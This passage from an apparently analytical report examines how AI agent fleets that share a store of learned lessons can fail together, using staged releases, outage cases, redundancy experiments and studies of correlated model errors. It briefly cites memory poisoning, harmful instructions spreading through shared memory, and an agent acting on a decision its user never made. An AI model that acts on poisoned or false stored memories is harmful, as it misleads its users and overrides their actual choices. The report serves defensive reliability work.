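A full release could reveal the problem sooner, because the whole fleet does 1,140 tasks in under two minutes, but it would leave no instances working without the lesson, so the results could only be compared with past ones. People also need time to find the cause and withdraw the lesson. Google's engineers reacted almost at once and still needed 40 minutes. In that time, this whole fleet would do nearly 27,000 more tasks with the bad lesson, compared with 267 if only the first 1 percent had it.

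### Loud, quiet and delayed faults

Staged release works best when a fault makes nearly every task fail. With a normal failure rate of 2 percent, three failures in a row would happen by chance only eight times in a million. A hundred instances do three tasks in less than half a minute, so a program could stop the release almost immediately.

Small effects take far longer to detect. If a lesson raises the failure rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, a test needs about 315,000 tasks in each group, which would take the first 1 percent of the fleet 33 days. The time needed to detect the reversed build order falls between these extremes. If one machine in a hundred is clean, the visible failure rate rises from 2 to about 3 percent, and detecting that takes about 3,800 tasks, or nearly ten hours. The faulty builds on all the other machines would not appear in the count.

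Most lessons also come up much less often than four times an hour. A thousand agents read the build lesson in a month, so a first group of 1 percent would include only ten of them. Even if half the fleet had the lesson and half didn't, collecting 1,140 uses on each side would take more than two months. For such a lesson, running both orders on a clean machine is much more informative than watching a small group. Statistical monitoring suits changes that affect nearly every task, such as a new model, a new curator or an instruction that all agents read.

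The company may also release many lessons from the store at once. If it tests 100 harmless lessons a day at the 5 percent level, two or three will look harmful by chance, and the company will withdraw them. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a fault will also miss one harmful lesson in five.

During Cloudflare's outage, some customers were still on an older version of the program, which kept running when it received the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked suspected bots would therefore have turned away real visitors. A monitor that counted only error messages would not have detected this problem.

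Staged release can also miss a fault that is triggered only later. CrowdStrike and Google both released their faulty code in stages, and it passed because nothing had triggered the faults yet. Google's code ran without trouble for two weeks, and CrowdStrike's for almost five months.

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 followed a similar pattern. *Inside the 24 hours that broke Microsoft* (McLeod, 2026) traces the day-long failure of Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, to a fix Microsoft had rolled out in July. According to Microsoft (2026), the defect appeared only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic to others, which spread the failure.

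Even a staged release that lasted a month would probably have missed this defect. A lesson can be just as slow to cause harm. For example, "delete logs after 90 days to save space" would look like good advice until an auditor asked for the logs. It could also become harmful if a project started keeping its only copy of other data in the same folder. The company therefore has to keep measuring a lesson's effects after releasing it to everyone, and be able to withdraw it months later.

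### Instructions and memories shared by agents

The faults so far were in ordinary software. No public report appears to document a fleet-wide failure caused by lessons that agents learned and shared. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because most commercial stores opened in 2026 and a bad lesson's effects can look like an agent's everyday mistakes.

Outages in general were common. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine reported between November 12 and 17, 2026, at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic. The press attributed none of them to an attack. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that the outages were related to work on fixing vulnerabilities, but reports explicitly mentioned such work only for the agency's own outage. The list contains no evidence that shared agent memory caused any of them.

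The closest documented case involves an instruction that people wrote. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins every session with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in any score. After users complained that the agent had become worse, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

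A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it were a fall from 80 to 77 percent of tasks solved, a test would need about 2,900 tasks with the line and 2,900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The line also caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might have shown a smaller effect or none. Agents receive lessons from a shared store in varying combinations, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

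Two earlier changes had also made the agent worse. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent did, and a separate fault made it forget its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The company had dealt with both by April 10, before it added the new line. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. A store that adds lessons every day would make it even harder to tell which change caused a decline.

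Anthropic now tests each prompt change on a broad set of tasks for each model. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable.

Reports about shared memory itself describe problems on a much smaller scale. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning as it worked and seeing it attribute to him a decision he had never made and that was the opposite of what he wanted. An earlier agent had written the false decision into a document, and the later one treated it as his. Ward stopped the agent and corrected it, but he caught the mistake only because he happened to be watching. Quasa's *AI Agents Can Retain Poisoned Web Claims for Months* (2026) covers demonstrations in which false claims from web pages stayed in an agent's memory, and notes that there was no evidence of widespread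 commercial exploitation.

Cloudflare has built something close to a shared store of experience from its own outages. Its engineers write rules based on past incidents, and once company experts approve them, AI agents check every proposed code change against them. One rule forbids the command that crashed the program in November 2025. Cloudflare states that these rules would have stopped both of its 2025 outages, which is plausible but unsurprising, since it wrote them with those outages in mind. It is unknown how well they would catch new kinds of fault. A mistaken rule would affect reviews across the whole company, but it would probably only waste time, because the agents just send suspect changes to a person.

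### When the agents keep working

An agent with a bad lesson usually keeps working, unlike a crashed computer, so its output can be mistaken for a good result. In the sessions where Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, it went on editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it was doing so. The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and 15 days passed between the faulty release and the repair.

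Some of what an agent does in that time can't be undone. Suppose a new lesson tells agents to empty a temporary folder before each build, and in one project in a hundred that folder holds the only copy of a customer's data. If all 10,000 instances get the lesson and the company withdraws it after 30 minutes, agents will have deleted the data of about 200 customers. If only a first group of 1 percent gets it, they will have deleted the data of about two. Rolling back takes seconds in both cases, but it restores only the store of lessons, so the customers' data stays deleted.

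A company can reduce this harm by limiting what agents may do while a lesson is being tested. Agents could move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, and draft messages without sending them. Cloudflare similarly releases some changes to its free customers first, and updates its most critical services more slowly. But a test restricted to safe actions or unimportant projects may never reach the situation where the lesson does damage, so the company should also lift the restrictions gradually.

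Agents are easier to repair than crashed computers because each one can read the corrected lesson at the start of its next session. The work they have already done still needs checking, even if the store's records show which agents read the bad lesson. At five minutes each, checking 20,000 tasks takes nearly 1,700 hours, while checking 200 takes about 17.

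## Common-mode failure and the case for keeping agents different

CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers within 78 minutes because they all ran the same sensor. Engineers usually guard against a failing part by adding spares, but a spare helps only if it doesn't fail along with the original. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. A shared store could weaken a fleet's checks in the same way, because an agent that has read a wrong lesson is unlikely to notice the mistake when another agent follows it.

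### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of three units has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model to allow for common causes. It assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures, written β, comes from something that disables every unit at once. If p is a unit's chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is about

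βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is less than one in a million. The chance that all three units fail is about 0.001, a thousand times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding a fourth unit would hardly change it, but halving β would halve it.

According to a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, models of common-mode failure apply to groups of components that are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The instances in a fleet have the same AI model, instructions and tools, and a shared store of experience also gives them the same lessons.

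Most instances aren't spares for one another, though, because each has its own task. Suppose 10,000 instances each do one task a day, and 1 percent of tasks fail. If the failures are independent, about 100 tasks fail every day. If they all come from one shared cause, all 10,000 tasks fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is the same, but on the bad day no agent can catch another's mistake, and the company has 10,000 tasks to repair at once.

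### Why separate work still fails together

Even programs that people write separately tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) call θ(x) the share of all programs written for a task that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

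p² + σ²,

where p is the average of θ(x) and σ² is its variance. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

The table applies this to agents that fail on 1 percent of tasks.

| Where an agent fails | Chance that two agents both fail | Chance that the second fails if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every task | 0.0001 | 1% |
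| 10% of the time on a tenth of tasks, never on the rest | 0.001 | 10% |
| Always on 1% of tasks, never on the rest | 0.01 | 100% |

When every agent follows the same wrong lesson, a second agent adds nothing, as in the last row. Agents came close to this in the shared-memory tests by Li and colleagues, where they nearly always repeated a false claim if nothing contradicted it.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need. In one hypothetical case, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10 percent of programs to fail. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, although five would have been enough if they had failed independently. When more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding voters raises the failure rate. If 60 percent fail, a vote of three fails 65 percent of the time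 and a vote of 11 fails 75 percent. Therefore, once most agents have read a bad lesson, polling more of them makes a wrong majority more likely.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. A covariance replaces the variance and measures whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If a program built by one method fails only on a tenth of inputs, and a program built by the other fails only on a different tenth, the two never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

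In the same way, an agent without the store can be a useful check on one that reads it. Suppose a wrong lesson makes the agent with the store fail on 1 percent of tasks, while the other agent has a 1 percent chance of failing on any task. Both would fail on only 0.01 percent of tasks, compared with 1 percent if both had read the lesson.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

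The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstandings of geometry. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

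Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of using several versions of a program, and some of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate, and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their critics had never tested independence in their own experiments. They add that the critics' 64-page specification dictated algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's six-page one. A NASA-led project that included one of the critics tested independence with 20 programs and also rejected it, as reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

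Redundancy can still be useful when programs don't fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated their experiment with AI coding agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. The table shows the average number of failures per million inputs in all three experiments.

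| Experiment | Programs | One program | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA-led project | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 |

Voting reduced failures in every experiment, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Based on the individual failure counts of Knight and Leveson's programs, a vote of three would have failed about once per million inputs if their failures had been independent. The actual rate was 40 per million.

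The gain for coding agents is also less impressive than it looks. One program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all failures, while the others failed about 173 times on average. Much of the benefit of voting therefore came from outvoting one bad program. Many of the others had the same fault. They drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

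Using different agent systems did little to reduce shared failures. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same system and 55 percent of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs shared a specification that was partly ambiguous, so a clearer one might have removed some of the overlap.

These experiments can show that programs fail together too often, but they can't prove that a system is safe enough for critical use. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare.

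### Different models, similar mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study companies that rank job applicants. If two companies use the same ranking, the second hires the next person on a list with the same errors. Two less accurate but independent rankings can lead to better hires overall, even though each company, choosing for itself, would pick the more accurate algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. These results apply only loosely to agents in a fleet, which seldom compete for the same thing.

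In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to the agreement in the smaller set and seven in the larger.

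The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such estimate depends on what the analyst counts as independent and which models and questions they include. With some choices, the apparent monoculture almost disappears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

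However, if both agents accept the same tempting wrong answer, the second agent's check fails, whether the models share a flaw or the question is just hard.

The effective number of agents shows how quickly overlap removes the benefit of numbers. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses this idea and notes that the result can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents are worth about five.

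Copies of one model have even more errors in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had agents estimate unknown quantities and averaged the answers in teams of 30. Across four sets of questions, the typical team's error was only 1 to 2 percent smaller than a single agent's. If the answers had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been 57 to 85 percent.

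Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, deliberately varied the models in 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. With two copies of the same model, both agents failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either did. The model failed on about 38 percent of tasks, so if the copies had failed independently, the overlap would have been about 23 percent. With models from different vendors, the overlap was still 79 percent. A handoff causes some overlap because the second agent works from the first one's output. After adjusting for how often each model failed, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using two different models weakened the link between the agents' failures, but using models from different vendors made no reliable further difference.

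### What a shared store adds

Copies of one model already share many faults, so giving them a shared store may not make their failures much more correlated. Nobody appears to have measured how much more often such copies fail together when they also share a store. The closest evidence is about how bad material spreads. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which harmful instructions spread more easily through shared memory than through separate memories. It also describes "memory contagion", in which a biased judge's errors reach later agents through stored trajectories, and reports that researchers found no safe level of contamination.

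The build-order example shows what an experiment would need to measure. Suppose, as before, that an agent without a lesson gets the order right four times out of five. With a store, every agent follows the lesson, so either they all get the order right or they all get it wrong.

| Condition | Chance that one agent is wrong | Chance that two agents are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No store, separate guesses | 20% | 4% |
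| Store whose lessons are right 80% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Store whose lessons are right 95% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| Store whose lessons are right 99% of the time | 1% | 1% |

A store improves the work of a single agent if its lessons are right more than 80 percent of the time. But unless the lessons are right more than 96 percent of the time, the store also raises the chance that two agents make the same mistake. A company that relies on one agent to check another therefore needs more accurate lessons than a company that doesn't.

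The gap between those thresholds shrinks if the agents would have made the same guesses anyway, because a store then adds fewer joint errors. With the 90 percent overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues found, two agents without a store would both be wrong about 19 percent of the time, so a store would reduce joint errors if its lessons were right more than 81 percent of the time. It is unknown whether the overlap is as high for facts about a private repository, where copies of a model may differ more in their guesses than they do on general problems.

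An experiment could settle this by giving pairs of agents the same tasks with a shared store, separate stores, or no store, then counting single and joint failures. If a shared store raised joint failures from 6 to 7 percent of tasks, an experiment with about 9,500 pairs in each condition would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. That is large, but Bhardwaj and colleagues have already run an experiment of similar size.

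### The case for sharing anyway

A fault in the model occurs in every copy, whether or not the copies share a store. With a shared store, one correct lesson can repair the fault everywhere at once, whereas agents without one would each have to discover the repair. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a similar trade-off in conventional programs, where testing and repair make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. For work that nobody checks, the average number of failures depends only on reliability, so a company should accept the loss of diversity.

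Diversity also costs money. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), producing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as producing one, although language models have made each version much cheaper. Agents with separate stores also lose the benefit of pooling, which averaged 4.3 percentage points over isolated learning in FedSkillGit's comparison.

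Mixing models can lower quality too, if some are much weaker than others. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read the official hazard statements for chemicals. On chemicals with several statements, the models failed on 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 attempts, and a majority vote failed on 1 of 70. The vote protected well against choosing the worst model but was no better than the best one. With only seven such chemicals, the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish the vote from the best model. The combining step can also fail, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voting program with a 5 percent failure rate would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

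Agents sometimes do better when they make the same errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20 percent of the time. If the work fails only when both are wrong, independent errors cause failure 4 percent of the time and fully shared errors 20 percent. If the work fails when either is wrong, independent errors cause failure 36 percent of the time and fully shared errors 20 percent. Two agents whose parts must fit together are in the second situation, so a shared lesson helps them even if it doesn't make either agent more accurate.

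Such agents may need a common store to work together at all. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents using GPT-6 Astra succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 trials with a shared store and in none of 50 with private ones. A second implementation of the experiment gave almost the same result, with 47 successes for shared stores and none for private ones. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded with either kind of store, because they rarely wrote anything for their partners to read.

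### Separate stores for separate groups

A company could divide a fleet of a thousand instances into ten groups, each with its own store, so that a wrong lesson would reach 100 instances instead of all of them. Each group would need to work out the build order for itself, but that would take only 100 minutes in total, compared with the 167 hours that the whole fleet might spend without any store. The drawback is greater for rare problems. A fault that occurs once a year across the fleet would occur in any one group about once a decade, so the group would seldom have a lesson ready.

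Separate groups can also confirm one another's lessons. Three groups might work out the build order without seeing one another's stores, each with a four in five chance of being right. If their errors were independent, agreement among them would make the odds 64 to 1 that the order is right, compared with 4 to 1 for a single group. The true odds would be lower, because the groups run the same model and may start from the same guess.

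*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) calculates how much agents benefit from reading partly different documents. If three agents share three quarters of their reading, the variance of the team's average error is 17 percent lower than if they all read the same documents, and if they share none it is 67 percent lower. The calculation assumes that errors in different documents are unrelated, which would not hold if every group's curator learned from the same faulty manual.

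*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) advises counting separate sources of evidence instead of agents. If an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of them read the same outdated record, that single fault is enough to get a harmful action approved. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can't fix this, and neither can running the reviewers on different models. The paper supports these conclusions with proofs and simulations but does not test them on real agents.

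Groups of agents also have to stay separate in daily use, when people will want to pass good lessons between them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service that limits who can read a memory, records where it came from and controls how it moves between agents. Such controls let a company wait until several groups have found a lesson before sharing it more widely.

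### Agents that never read the store

A fleet loses few successes by keeping a small share of its instances away from the store. If it does 10,000 tasks a day and the store raises success by two percentage points, roughly ShareMem's average, doing 1 percent of the tasks without the store loses about two successes a day. In return, the company can see whether the store as a whole is still helping. If bad lessons raised the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent, the company would have an 80 percent chance of noticing after about 385 tasks without the store, which would take about four days.

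Sessions from these instances are also better evidence about a lesson, because the instances' choices don't come from the store. The instances can also keep working if the company has to switch the store off.

A small permanent group tests individual lessons poorly because it may meet the relevant task only a few times a month. The company could instead withhold each lesson at random from a few of the agents whose search would have returned it, so that every comparison involves a task on which the lesson matters.

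Reviewers that don't read the store can catch some of the mistakes its readers share, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose agents handle 10,000 tasks a day and a wrong lesson makes them fail on 100. A reviewer that hasn't read the store knows less and misjudges 5 percent of tasks at random. It catches about 95 of the 100 failures, whereas a reviewer that had read the lesson would catch none. But it also objects to about 495 tasks that the agents did correctly, so about five out of six objections are wrong. At five minutes each, resolving all 590 objections would take about 49 hours a day.

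Such reviewers are more practical to use when the curator promotes a lesson, because one review then protects every later reader, and a company might have a hundred proposals a day to review instead of 10,000 tasks. The reviewer could solve the original problem without seeing the proposed lesson, and read the lesson only if the two answers differ.

The reviewer should preferably run on a different model from the curator. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. However, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls labels such as the developer's name weak proxies for independence and recommends comparing how the models behave. A company could do this by giving each candidate reviewer a set of the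 curator's known mistakes and choosing the candidate that catches the most.

An ordinary program is even more different. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents choose portfolios by different methods. It warns that errors in a common language model could turn their apparent diversity into "a single hidden bet", and recommends adding programs that don't use a language model. For the build order, such a program could run the test on a clean machine. Its result wouldn't depend on the store or on any model's guess, but someone would first have to realise that the machine needs to be clean.
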